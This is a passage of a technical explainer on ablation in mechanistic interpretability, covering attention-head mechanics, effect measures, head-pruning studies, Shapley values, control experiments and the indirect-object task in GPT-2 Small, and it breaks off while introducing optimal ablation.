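# Ablation as a measure of what a model component does, and how far it can support a complete explanation

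## How an attention head works and how ablation measures its effect

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Ablation is a method for finding out which parts of the model those probabilities depend on. A researcher picks one component, replaces its output with a value that carries no relevant information about the text, runs the model again and measures how much the predictions change. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, note the parallel with standard methods in neuroscience. Some researchers treat ablation as the gold standard of evidence about a network's parts.

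Ablation is a method used in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out what algorithms a trained network runs by studying its internals. Researchers use ablation to rank components by how much worse the model does without them. They also use it to check explanations. After proposing a mechanism for a component, they remove everything else the component does and measure how much of its effect remains. Understanding both uses requires some knowledge of the parts of a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

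### The residual stream

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In GPT-2 Small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019 and that supplies many of the field's test cases, the list has 768 entries. The model then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP part (for multilayer perceptron), which processes each position on its own. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the outcome back in:

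vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel. The stream does no processing itself, and a component can influence later ones only through what it adds to the stream. This description is now standard, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, still builds on it.

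After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each of the roughly 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and rescaling the results to sum to one. Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all of them does not change the probabilities.

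Because the final vector is a sum, the logits are also a sum, with one contribution from each component. A normalisation step rescales the vector just before the unembedding, but the contributions still add up if the scale is held fixed at its value in the ordinary run, as McGrath and colleagues do. This suggests a way to look inside the model with little computation, called the logit lens, which multiplies any intermediate vector by the unembedding matrix and treats the result as a prediction. The logit lens shows roughly what the model would predict if it stopped halfway up the stack when it is applied to the residual stream there, and it can also be applied to a single component's output to show which tokens' logits that component raises or lowers.

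### Inside an attention head

The attention part of a layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 Small has twelve layers with twelve heads each, and researchers number both from zero, so L10H7 is head 7 of layer 10, the second-to-last layer. Programmers usually implement a layer's heads as one large matrix multiplication, but Elhage and colleagues showed that this is mathematically the same as letting each head work independently and add its own output to the stream. An experimenter can therefore remove one head without changing the others in its layer.

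What a head does is move information from earlier tokens, the sources, to the current one, the destination. Write x(S) for the residual stream vector at source S and x(D) for the one at destination D. The head first computes a score for every source up to and including D itself:

score(D, S) = x(D)ᵀ · QK · x(S)

Here QK is a matrix that combines two sets of learned weights, the query weights and the key weights. The head divides the scores by a constant and puts them through a softmax, which yields attention weights A(D, S) that are positive and sum to one. Separately, it computes a result vector for each source with a second matrix, OV, which combines the value and output weights:

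r(S) = OV · x(S)

The output is the sum of the result vectors, each multiplied by its attention weight:

output at D = Σ A(D, S) · r(S), summing over all sources S

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses this form in its study of L10H7. Elhage and colleagues use "result vector" for a quantity already summed over the sources, so the two papers differ only in vocabulary.

The formula splits the head into two parts. The QK circuit determines where the head attends, and the OV circuit determines what it writes when it attends there. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, describe the OV matrix as giving the output the head would have if it attended to only one position. Elhage and colleagues use a thought experiment to show why the two circuits can be studied separately. The model is run once to record all its attention weights, then run again with those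 weights frozen. If the model has no MLP layers, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, and the OV circuits alone determine that function.

The split also causes some of a model's mistakes. For example, a head may attend from "in" or "at" back to an earlier "keep" and help to complete both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". The OV circuit's output depends on the source token "keep" but not on the destination token, so it raises the logits of both "mind" and "bay", whichever preposition came last. The head therefore also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the one-layer models they analyzed.

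### Replacing the output

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, write the importance of a component as a difference:

importance = P(model with the component ablated) − P(intact model)

P is the researcher's chosen measure of performance. A positive importance means that ablation did harm if P is a loss, where higher is worse, and that it helped if P is a score where higher is better. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) use a score that measures how well a model's probabilities help to predict the time people spend reading each word. They set the attention weights of one head at a time to zero, recomputed the fit and subtracted the intact model's score, so a positive number marks a head whose removal made the model more humanlike.

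A second choice is what to compare the ablated model's predictions with. Li and Janson use the intact model's predictions, and they note that the true answers are a common alternative. Ablation can improve a model's score against the true answers, but not against the intact model's predictions, which the intact model already matches perfectly. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) report in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that several studies have found heads whose removal improves performance on the task.

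Ablation methods differ in what they substitute for the component's output. Zero ablation replaces the output with a vector of zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. Resample ablation replaces it with the component's output on another input, chosen at random. Counterfactual ablation replaces it with the component's output on a matched input that lacks the information needed for the task, for instance the same sentence with different names. A component's measured importance can differ severalfold between these methods.

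### Direct, indirect and total effect

A vector that a head writes into the residual stream goes straight to the unembedding matrix, but later components also read it and change what they write in response. McGrath and colleagues call the effect on the output through the first route the component's direct effect, and the effect through all other routes its indirect effect. The total effect is how much the output changes when later components are free to respond to a change in the vector.

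A network with two layers is enough to show how an experimenter tells them apart. Let f₀ and f₁ be the layers, each of which adds its output to the stream. The whole computation on an input x is then

G(x) = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input occurs four times in this expression, once for each path from input to output. Give every occurrence its own label:

f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

When all four places receive the same text, this is the original network. Feeding a different text into x₁ only changes the direct contribution of f₀ to the output, while f₁ still receives its original input, so the difference in output is the direct effect of f₀. Feeding the different text into x₃ only gives the indirect effect, and feeding it into both gives the total effect. In this small network, the direct and indirect effects sum exactly to the total effect. They may not once a softmax has turned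 the output into probabilities, and a deep model has many indirect routes.

The labelling trick comes from *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023). Path patching means intervening on a chosen connection between components and leaving the rest of the network as it was. An earlier study of GPT-2 Small introduced it for pairs of attention heads, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues generalised it to any set of paths through a network. Heimersheim and Nanda describe two cases that ordinary ablation, which replaces whole components, cannot distinguish. In the first, component A affects the output only through component B. In the second, A affects the output directly, and B takes A's output as input and boosts or dampens the signal. Patching the connection from A to the output distinguishes the cases, because that connection has an effect only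 in the second.

Applying the logit lens to a component's output is a quick way to measure its direct effect, and plain ablation is a quick way to measure its total effect. The total effect can be larger than the direct effect, because ablation may also disrupt whatever depends on the component, but it can be smaller when later components compensate for the loss.

Older papers use terms such as "total effect" differently. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought this kind of analysis to language models from medical statistics, where the standard example is a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, so the drug affects their health both directly and indirectly, through the aspirin. In the language model, an edit to the input corresponds to the drug, and a model component corresponds to the aspirin.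 After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%. When "man" replaced "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%. Vig and colleagues call this shift the total effect, and the part of it that passes through one component the indirect effect. They measure the indirect effect by leaving "nurse" in the text and giving the component the value it takes on "man". In McGrath and colleagues' terms, the same operation measures the component's total effect.

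### Scoring the change

Cross-entropy loss is the quantity that training minimises. At each position it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, a number that psycholinguists call surprisal. KL divergence compares the whole prediction before and after the ablation. With p(t) for the intact model's probability of token t and q(t) for the ablated model's, it is

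KL = Σ p(t) · ln( p(t) / q(t) ), summing over all tokens t

and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Task accuracy is the share of examples on which the right answer comes out on top.

An invented example shows how far these can differ for a single ablation. Suppose the text is "The Colosseum is in" and only three continuations are possible. The ablation lowers the probability of "Rome" from 70% to 50% and raises "Italy" from 20% to 30% and "Paris" from 10% to 20%.

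| Measure | Intact | Ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, if the text continues with "Rome" | 0.357 | 0.693 | +0.336 |
| Loss, if the text continues with "Italy" | 1.609 | 1.204 | −0.405 |
| KL divergence from the intact model | 0 | 0.085 | +0.085 |
| Logit difference, "Rome" minus "Paris" | 1.946 | 0.916 | −1.030 |
| Top answer is "Rome" | yes | yes | none |

The component is irrelevant when measured by accuracy, but when measured by loss it is helpful or harmful depending on how the text continues. KL divergence measures how much ablation changes the model's output distribution, regardless of whether the change is for better or worse. This is useful for accounting for everything a component does, but it is a drawback when studying a single task because the measure also includes changes unrelated to that task.

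Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference most when measures conflict. Components add to logits, so a component that always contributes one unit to the difference gets a score of one regardless of what the rest of the model does. Probabilities don't work this way, because the same boost of two logits can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. However, logit difference improves equally whether the right answer's logit rises or the wrong answer's falls, so if a model starts out confident in the wrong answer, damage that only flattens its predictions will look like an improvement.

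### Necessity, sufficiency and explanation

Someone who reports that a head "does" something may mean one of three things, each of which needs its own experiment: the behaviour fails without the head (necessity), the head is enough to produce the behaviour (sufficiency), or we know what the head computes (explanation).

Heimersheim and Nanda explain how to test necessity and sufficiency with a pair of prompts, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". To test necessity, the experimenter runs the model on the Colosseum prompt but replaces one component's output with its output from the Louvre prompt. If "Rome" is no longer the top prediction, the model needed that component. To test sufficiency, the experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and gives the component its output from the Colosseum prompt. If the model now predicts "Rome", restoring that component was enough.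 Both tests measure only the effect of what differs between the prompts. A component that responds to English text, or to text about a place, gives the same output on both, so neither test will reveal it, however much the model relies on it.

The necessity and sufficiency tests can identify different components. If a component C fires only when A and B both do, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, so the necessity test finds both. Restoring only one has no effect because the other is still corrupted, so the sufficiency test misses both. If C instead fires when either A or B does, the sufficiency test finds both, but the necessity test misses them because the uncorrupted one still activates C. A researcher who ran only the necessity test would wrongly dismiss both. Real models contain this second kind of arrangement, such as when a backup head takes over after the usual one fails. A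 null result from a single ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component does nothing.

A positive result for sufficiency can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head carries "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron's output brings back "Prize", although the neuron normally needs both the head's output and the embedding of "Peace".

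Neither test addresses the third claim. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call the search for the parts that matter "localisation", and they say it does not consider what those parts compute. Explaining a head requires stating a rule, such as "it lowers the logit of whatever word it attends to", that also holds on inputs other than the ones that suggested it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also insist on naming the dataset, because a component that follows one rule on a narrow set of prompts may do something different elsewhere.

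### The fraction explained

Ablation can put a number on an explanation if the experimenter removes everything except the proposed mechanism. For an attention head, the formula for its output shows where to cut: one can drop the terms for some source tokens, or keep only part of each result vector. The experiment compares two damaged models with the intact one. In the first, the whole component is gone. In the second, only the mechanism survives. Then

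fraction explained = 1 − (damage with only the mechanism kept) / (damage with the whole component ablated)

If ablating the whole head causes damage of 0.10 and keeping only the mechanism causes damage of 0.02, the fraction explained is 1 − 0.02/0.10, or 80%. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the formula for any set of paths and any measure of damage. The 76.9% that McDougall and colleagues report for L10H7 is a fraction of this type, with KL divergence as the measure of damage.

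The fraction explained can be negative. If keeping only the supposed mechanism raises the loss by 0.12, the fraction is −20%, meaning the model does better without the head than with the researcher's version of it. The fraction is also inflated for any hypothesis when full ablation raises the loss a lot. If full ablation raised it by 2.0, the same remaining increase of 0.02 would count as 99% explained. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn of this problem in networks that are usually right and confident, where swapping in an unrelated input raises the loss so much that even a poor hypothesis recovers nearly all of it.

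Averaging can also hide how damage is distributed. An average leftover damage of 0.02 per token could be spread evenly, or it could be zero on ninety-nine tokens and 2.0 on the hundredth, where the head perhaps does something the hypothesis omits. For applications where rare failures matter, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest looking at the worst case instead of the mean. The result also depends on whether we average before or after comparing losses. If the stripped-down model's loss is 0.05 too high on one text and 0.05 too low on another, averaging the losses before comparing them gives no damage, whereas averaging the absolute differences gives 0.05.

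A high fraction of performance recovered means little unless we know how much the experimenter removed. A hypothesis that every part of the component matters scores 100% by definition, because testing it involves removing nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda make the same point about circuits, the sets of components that researchers propose as responsible for a behaviour. They consider recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the components more impressive than recovering 90% with 10%.

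## Removing whole heads from translation, BERT and astronomy models

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, measured how many attention heads a trained transformer can lose before its performance suffers. They gave every head a gate, a number ξ that is either 1 or 0 and multiplies the head's output before the layer adds the outputs together:

attention output = Σ ξₕ · (output of head h), summing over the heads in the layer

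With every gate at 1, this is the ordinary model. Setting one gate to 0 is zero ablation of that head.

They did this in an English-to-French translation model and in BERT, a 2018 model that reads a whole text at once, which they had trained further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The translation model has an encoder, which reads the English sentence, and a decoder, which writes the French one. Encoder heads attend within the English sentence, decoder heads within the French text written so far, and encoder-decoder heads from the French to the English. Each kind has six layers of 16 heads. BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads.

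### One head at a time, then all but one

Michel and colleagues removed the translation model's 96 encoder heads one at a time. Only 8 removals made a statistically significant difference, and four of those improved the translations. The researchers scored translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The intact model scored 36.05, and the most damaging removal lowered the score by 0.53. At their threshold of p < 0.01, about one head in 96 would pass by chance. Most of BERT's heads could also be removed individually with little change in accuracy. Michel and colleagues concluded that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model".

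They then removed every head in a layer except the one that gave the best score. This didn't significantly lower the score for any layer of BERT or for most layers of the translation model, but in the translation model's last layer of encoder-decoder attention it lowered the score by more than 13.5 BLEU, over a third of the total. Choosing the head on the same data used for scoring inflates the score, so they also chose it on one dataset and tested it on another. There was still no significant drop for any layer of BERT, but there was one for half of the translation model's layers.

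Both experiments left the other layers intact. To remove heads across the whole model, Michel and colleagues ranked them by how steeply the loss changes as a head's gate starts to close, then removed them in steps of 10%, lowest-ranked first. The translation model could lose 20% of its heads and BERT 40% without noticeable harm, but performance fell sharply after that. Some of this fall may be many small losses adding up, since removing a head can have a small effect even when it has no significant one. But pruning worked less well when Michel and colleagues ordered the heads by how much damage removing each one alone had done, so the single-head scores were not the best guide to which heads the model could lose together.

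The scores carried over to other data. For both models, a head's effect on one test set correlated at above 0.5 with its effect on a second set from a different domain. The effect of removing heads also changed during training. In the first epochs of a smaller German-to-English model, performance fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, regardless of which ones they were. From the tenth epoch, up to 40% of the heads could be removed while the model kept 85–90% of its BLEU score.

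### Pruning with retraining

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed a much larger share of heads by letting training choose the gates. They started from a finished English-to-Russian model with 48 encoder heads and continued training it on

translation loss + λ · (expected number of open gates)

A larger λ raises the penalty on each open gate, so more of them close. On one standard dataset, the model lost 38 of its 48 encoder heads and its score fell by 0.15 BLEU. On film and television subtitles, it kept only four heads and its score fell by 0.25 BLEU.

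Before pruning, Voita and colleagues had identified heads with recognisable roles. Some attended to the next or previous word, some linked words in a grammatical relation such as verb and subject, and one in the first layer attended to the rarest words in the sentence. Pruning removed these heads last. With 17 heads left, the model still had at least one for every role.

The encoder kept learning while the gates closed, so the surviving heads could take over work from the four-fifths that were removed. Voita and colleagues froze the decoder to stop that work from moving there. Their result shows how few encoder heads a good translation model needs, but the original model may have been using more. Michel and colleagues, who did no retraining, could remove only 20% of the heads from their translation model. The models and datasets differ, but retraining probably explains much of the gap.

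### When either of two heads is enough

Necessity tests and importance scores from single removals both miss components that can replace each other. Suppose heads A and B help carry a name to the position where the model uses it, and the model scores 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. If either head is enough, removing just one leaves the score at 1, so each head gets an importance score of 0, even though removing both lowers the model's score to 0. If the model needs both heads, for instance because each carries half of the name, removing either one lowers the score from 1 to 0. Each head then gets an importance score of 1, and the two add up to twice the model's total score.

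| Damage to the score | Either head suffices | The model needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A only | 0 | 1 |
| Remove B only | 0 | 1 |
| Remove A and B | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of each head | ½ | ½ |

The obvious remedy is to remove several heads at once. This works if the researcher knows which heads to group, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with their size. GPT-2 Small has 144 heads, which make 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and more than three heads may be redundant with each other.

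The last row of the table comes from the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. *Shapley Head Pruning* (2022) applies it to heads with Michel and colleagues' gates. Start with every head switched off and switch them on one by one in a random order. A head's contribution is the rise in the score at the moment it comes on, and its Shapley value is the average contribution over all possible orders:

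φₕ = average of [ V(heads already on, plus h) − V(heads already on) ]

V is the model's score minus its score with all heads off. If either head A or head B is enough on its own, whichever is turned on first gets the full point and the other gets nothing, so each averages half a point. Redundant heads no longer score zero, and the values always add up to the performance of the whole set.

Calculating Shapley values exactly for N heads requires the score of every possible subset of heads, or 2^N evaluations. For GPT-2 Small that is about 2 × 10⁴³. *Linguistically Grounded Analysis of Language Models using Shapley Head Values* (2024) instead estimates the values from a sample of orders in which heads are removed. The method stops following an order once fewer than half of the heads remain, and stops sampling a head once the sign of its value is known with enough confidence. Skipping the cases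 with few heads left saves computation, but redundancy shared among many heads would show in those cases.

Shapley values also have the limitation that averaging divides the credit fairly between heads but discards information about how they interact. In the table, each head gets a half whether the model needs both heads or only one of them. Reporting single and joint removals side by side preserves this difference.

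### Random heads and other tasks' heads

A drop in performance also means little unless we know what removing other components would have done. A common control is to remove the same number of heads at random. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), for example, compares the effect of removing the k heads most sensitive to the content of a reasoning problem with the average effect of removing k random heads, over five random selections.

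In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) compared five attention heads in GPT-2 Small with 1,000 random selections of heads. The model read four words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth. Huang chose the five heads whose removal did the most damage on half of the examples and tested them on the other half. Zeroing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of the 1,000 random selections had as large an effect as the chosen five.

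The five heads therefore matter much more than most. To test whether they matter for copying in particular, Huang also zeroed them on addition problems. The damage to copying exceeded the damage to addition by 0.139, but 7.8% of random selections of heads showed a gap at least as large. In a bigger rerun, the gap shrank to 0.056, and 27.4% of random selections matched or exceeded it. Addition is a rough comparison because GPT-2 Small got none of the sums right, so only its confidence could change, but these results still don't justify calling the five heads copying heads.

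Huang also found a programming error that is easy to make. Standard code joins the twelve heads' results end to end and multiplies them by one matrix, so every entry of the layer's output mixes all the heads. Zeroing a head-sized slice after that multiplication removes a little of every head. To remove a single head, its slice has to be zeroed before the multiplication. On the same task, scores from the wrong and right versions correlated at only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

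Results from reasoning models also show why ablations need comparing with other tasks. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for heads that became active when a model learned to reason step by step. In a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 1.5 billion parameters, zeroing a group of these heads lowered the score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 30.0% to 26.6%. The competition has only 30 problems a year, so this is a fall of about one problem. Zeroing a group of heads found with trivia questions lowered the score to zero, so the smaller fall doesn't by itself show that the first group are reasoning heads. In the version with 7 billion parameters, zeroing the reasoning group raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%, and zeroing the trivia group raised it to 50.0%.

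### Do a task's components matter for that task?

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, systematically compared six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five language models of up to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they estimated the importance of every attention head and MLP layer and listed the top 10%. The components on at least half of these lists formed the task's circuit. Testing every component by ablation would have taken too long, so they estimated importance from gradients with two existing methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

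They then zeroed the whole circuit and measured accuracy on new examples. As a control, they zeroed a random set with the same numbers of heads and MLP layers, all from outside the circuit. On five of the six tasks, removing the circuit lowered accuracy clearly more than removing the control set did, so by the usual standard those circuits are necessary.

However, the circuits are hardly specific to their tasks. Li and Subramani measured how much accuracy a task loses when they remove its own circuit and how much it loses, on average, when they remove the circuit of one of the other five tasks. The difference was 0.7 percentage points for circuits found with EAP-IG and 5.4 points for those found with RelP. Removing the addition circuit damages performance on science questions about as much as removing the science circuit does. This is mainly because the circuits overlap. In Llama 3.2 3B,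 all six EAP-IG circuits shared 14 MLP layers and three attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the start-of-text marker, whatever the task.

A random control can't show that a set of components serves one task in particular. Most components matter little, so removing a set that the model needs for every task will do much more damage than removing a random set. The experimenter also has to remove the set and test the model on other tasks.

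Some parts passed this test. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with individual MLP neurons, and the gap between a task's own circuit and the others rose to 29.4 points (EAP-IG) and 26.8 points (RelP). But neuron circuits varied from example to example. Neurons that recurred on at least half of the lists made up about 4% of a typical list, compared with 78–89% for heads and MLP layers. Among the larger components, the addition circuit was also an exception. Removing the parts that were in it but not in another task's circuit cut accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

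Zero is a questionable replacement value because a model may never have encountered such an output in training, so Li and Subramani repeated the main experiments with mean ablation, replacing each output with its average over altered versions of the task's prompts. The accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.97, and the gaps stayed small, at 1.6 points for heads and 6.9 for MLP layers. The lack of specificity is therefore not an artefact of using zeros. It is still unclear how much we can learn about attention heads from this result, because MLP layers dominate many of these circuits and a model probably needs most of its MLP layers for any task. The circuits also depend strongly on the choice of gradient method. Those that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task overlapped less (0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1) than those that EAP-IG found for two different tasks (0.56).

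### Disturbances of equal size

Even with other parts as controls, the damage could have another explanation. Replacing an output moves the residual stream by some distance, and some places in a network may be fragile to any movement of that size. Kousar and Zia (2026) designed a control for this in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*. MambaVision is a family of image classifiers that combines attention with Mamba, another way of passing information along a sequence. Kousar and Zia studied whole blocks of each kind, not single heads.

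Mean ablation changes the stream by the difference between the block's average output and its actual output. Suppose this difference is (3, 0, −4, 0), a vector of length 5. Kousar and Zia shuffle its entries to get, say, (0, −4, 0, 3). The new vector has the same length and is added at the same place, but it is unrelated to what the block computed. If the real ablation does more damage than the shuffled one, the excess comes from losing the block's content. If they do equal damage, the size and place of the change are enough to explain the damage.

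In the smallest MambaVision model, removing one of its twelve blocks lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, from 82.19%. The shuffled versions lowered it by the same amount to within 0.05 points on average. The control can detect content, since in DeiT-Small, an image model that uses only attention, real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than shuffling did. A block's place mattered a great deal in MambaVision, where removing one block lowered accuracy by 0.58 points and removing another lowered it by 0.08, although both removals moved the stream by similar relative amounts.

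Removing all six attention blocks of the same model together lowered its score by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the six separate losses. Kousar and Zia also shuffled all six at once, using the same shuffle for neighbouring blocks so that their disturbances still added up as before, and this lowered the score by 7.8 points. So the attention blocks together carry a lot of content, and removing them one at a time hid nearly all of it, as with heads A and B in the toy example. Across three model sizes and both kinds of block, the loss from joint removal was between 3.7 and 8.4 times the sum of the single losses. Kousar and Zia tested only image models, and heads in a language model could behave more like the layers of DeiT-Small.

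### Head 3 of an astronomy model

Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, nevertheless call head ablation the "strongest available method" for validating explanations of how a model works. They argue that other methods only observe. A map of attention weights shows where a head attends, and a probe (a small model trained to read some property from a head's output) shows that the output contains that information. Neither shows that the rest of the model uses the information. Ablation changes the model, so if performance drops, the head must have been contributing. Kadem and Zheng acknowledge that zeroing outputs can push a model into unnatural states, and that two redundant heads can both look unimportant.

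In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model*, Zhang, Bietti and colleagues (2026) used probes and ablation on the same heads, so their study is a good test of this argument. The model, AION-1, has an encoder with twelve blocks of twelve heads each. They used it to predict redshift, the stretching of a galaxy's light by the expansion of the universe, which astronomers use to estimate distance. They measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always guesses the average. When the model was given nine numbers, mostly the galaxy's brightness at different wavelengths, R² was 0.869. Adding an image raised it to 0.931.

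Most of this gain arises in the first block. Of the twelve heads there, Head 1 looked the most important in the probes because its output was the best for predicting both redshift and how far the galaxy's light spreads across the sky. But zeroing Head 1 changed R² by less than 0.002, even among the most extended galaxies. Zeroing Head 3, which was unremarkable on most of the probes, lowered R² by 0.052. Zeroing the next most important head in the block lowered it by 0.003. Zhang and colleagues also used gradients to screen all 144 heads and ablated the five most promising ones outside the first block. The largest effect on R² was 0.005. Head 3 mattered most for galaxies with a lot of dust, which dims and reddens their light. In the dustiest fifth of the sample, removing it lowered R² by 0.108.

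Kadem and Zheng are right in this case, because an observer with only the probes would have chosen the wrong head. Besides removing Head 3, Zhang and colleagues did the reverse, leaving it intact and replacing the outputs of the other eleven heads in the block with their averages. R² stayed at 0.928, which rules out a large shared contribution from those eleven heads that single ablations miss. Head 3 also kept its rank when they changed the ablation method.

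Despite the null result for Head 1, the model does use how far a galaxy's light spreads. When Zhang and colleagues replaced each galaxy in the images with a compact blob of the same brightness, R² fell to 0.556. Information about the spread is available in many places. A probe on the other eleven heads recovers it as well as a probe on Head 1 alone, and when Zhang and colleagues erased it from the first block's output, a probe could recover it again after the next block's attention. Changing the input revealed a dependence that ablating the most informative head had missed, so head ablation isn't always the strongest way to show that a model uses some piece of information.

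A drop after ablation may also overstate what a head contributes. In the dustiest fifth, removing Head 3 left R² at 0.754, below the 0.774 that the model reaches with no image. If the head only supplied the benefit of the image, removing it should not have lowered R² below 0.774. Some of the drop probably comes from later parts of the model receiving a combination of signals they were not trained on, though the difference is small.

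Zhang and colleagues then tried to trace where Head 3's effect goes. Four of the five heads they had ablated outside the first block had met their threshold for importance, and these seemed most likely to pass the effect on. They used path patching to cut the connection from Head 3 to each of the four in turn, and no single connection accounted for more than 7% of the loss in R². Because the effect might travel through several heads at once, they also removed Head 3 while holding all four at their normal outputs. In the dustiest fifth, this prevented only 3% of the damage, about the same as holding four control heads. They didn't test the MLP layers, and many weak connections could still add up to a large effect. Head 3 may also act directly through the residual stream.

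They also don't know what Head 3 computes. It attends from the image to the brightness measurements, which suggests several operations familiar to astronomers. If it corrected for dust in the Milky Way, part of its output should vary with the amount of that dust, but the correlation was −0.03. If it recorded how colour or brightness varies across the galaxy, its output should follow maps of that variation, but it hardly did. If it reconciled disagreements between the image and the brightness measurements, removing it should do the most harm where the two disagree most, but the loss in R² was 0.066 in the fifth of galaxies with the least disagreement and 0.031 in the fifth with the most. Ablation served the purpose Kadem and Zheng claim for it in this last test, but only because someone had first proposed a mechanism that predicted where the damage should fall.

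## GPT-2 Small completing a name: one task under six kinds of ablation

Researchers have compared ablation methods most closely on a small task called indirect object identification, or IOI. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" and has to supply the next word, "John". A model can do this by identifying which of the two names occurs twice and choosing the other. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 Small does the task and assigned roles to 26 of its attention heads.

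The usual score is the logit difference between the two names:

score = logit("John") − logit("Mary")

A score of 3 means that the model assigns "John" about 20 times the probability of "Mary". A component that raises the logits of all the names in the text equally doesn't change this score, so the score measures only how likely one name is relative to the other.

### Lost information and false information

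Suppose one head carries the name "John" to the end of the sentence. If an experimenter replaces that head's output with the output it produces on a sentence about Alice and Bob, the rest of the model no longer receives "John" from this head and may receive "Alice" instead.

Li and Janson call the first effect deletion and the second spoofing. Deletion removes information that the model would have used. Spoofing inserts information that is wrong for this input. The model may then process the text as if it were a different one and predict "Alice". Or the inserted name may conflict with other components' output about Mary and John, which puts later layers into states that never occurred in training, where their behaviour can be arbitrary.

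Giving a model the wrong information can do far more damage than removing the right information. Suppose a classifier sees only two inputs, gives each its own label with complete certainty, and relies on one component to tell them apart. If that component's information is removed, the sensible prediction is 50% for each label, and the KL divergence from the original prediction is ln 2, or about 0.69. This number measures how much the component's information contributed. If the component instead delivers the signal for the other input, the classifier is certain of the wrong label, and the KL divergence is infinite and no longer measures that contribution.

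Ablation methods can also give conflicting results for a component that carries no information. If a head writes the same vector on every text, later layers adapt to that vector during training and may fail badly without it. Zero ablation removes the vector, which can make the head look vital. Mean ablation changes nothing, because the vector's average is the vector itself, so the head looks irrelevant.

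Mean ablation has its own weakness when later parts of the network respond to a threshold. Suppose a component outputs 0 on 90% of inputs and 10 on the other 10%, and a later unit fires whenever it receives more than 0.5. The average output is 1, a value the component never produces. Because 1 is above the threshold, mean ablation makes the unit fire on every input.

| Replacement for the component's output | Later unit | Share of inputs on which the unit is wrong |
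|---|---|---|
| Mean (1) | always fires | 90% |
| Output on a random other input | fires 10% of the time, at random | 18% |
| Best constant (0) | never fires | 10% |

Resampling gives an error of 18%. On the tenth of inputs where the unit should fire, it stays silent 90% of the time, and on the other nine tenths, where it should stay silent, it fires 10% of the time. The total is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Without information from the component, the lowest possible error is 10%, so the other 8 percentage points come from the replacement value.

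Zero is the best constant here only because of where the scale starts. If the component's outputs were −10 and 0 and the threshold were −9.5, the network would perform the same computation, yet zero ablation would make the unit fire on every input and raise the errors from 10% to 90%.

### The least damaging constant

Li and Janson propose replacing the output with whichever constant does the least harm, a method they call optimal ablation. For any constant a, let g(a) be the average loss when the component outputs a on every text:

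g(a) = average over texts x of loss( model on x with the output fixed at a, intact model on x )

The optimal constant a* is the value of a that minimizes g(a). This loss is zero for the intact model, so g(a*) equals the loss gap, which is the rise in loss that the ablation causes.

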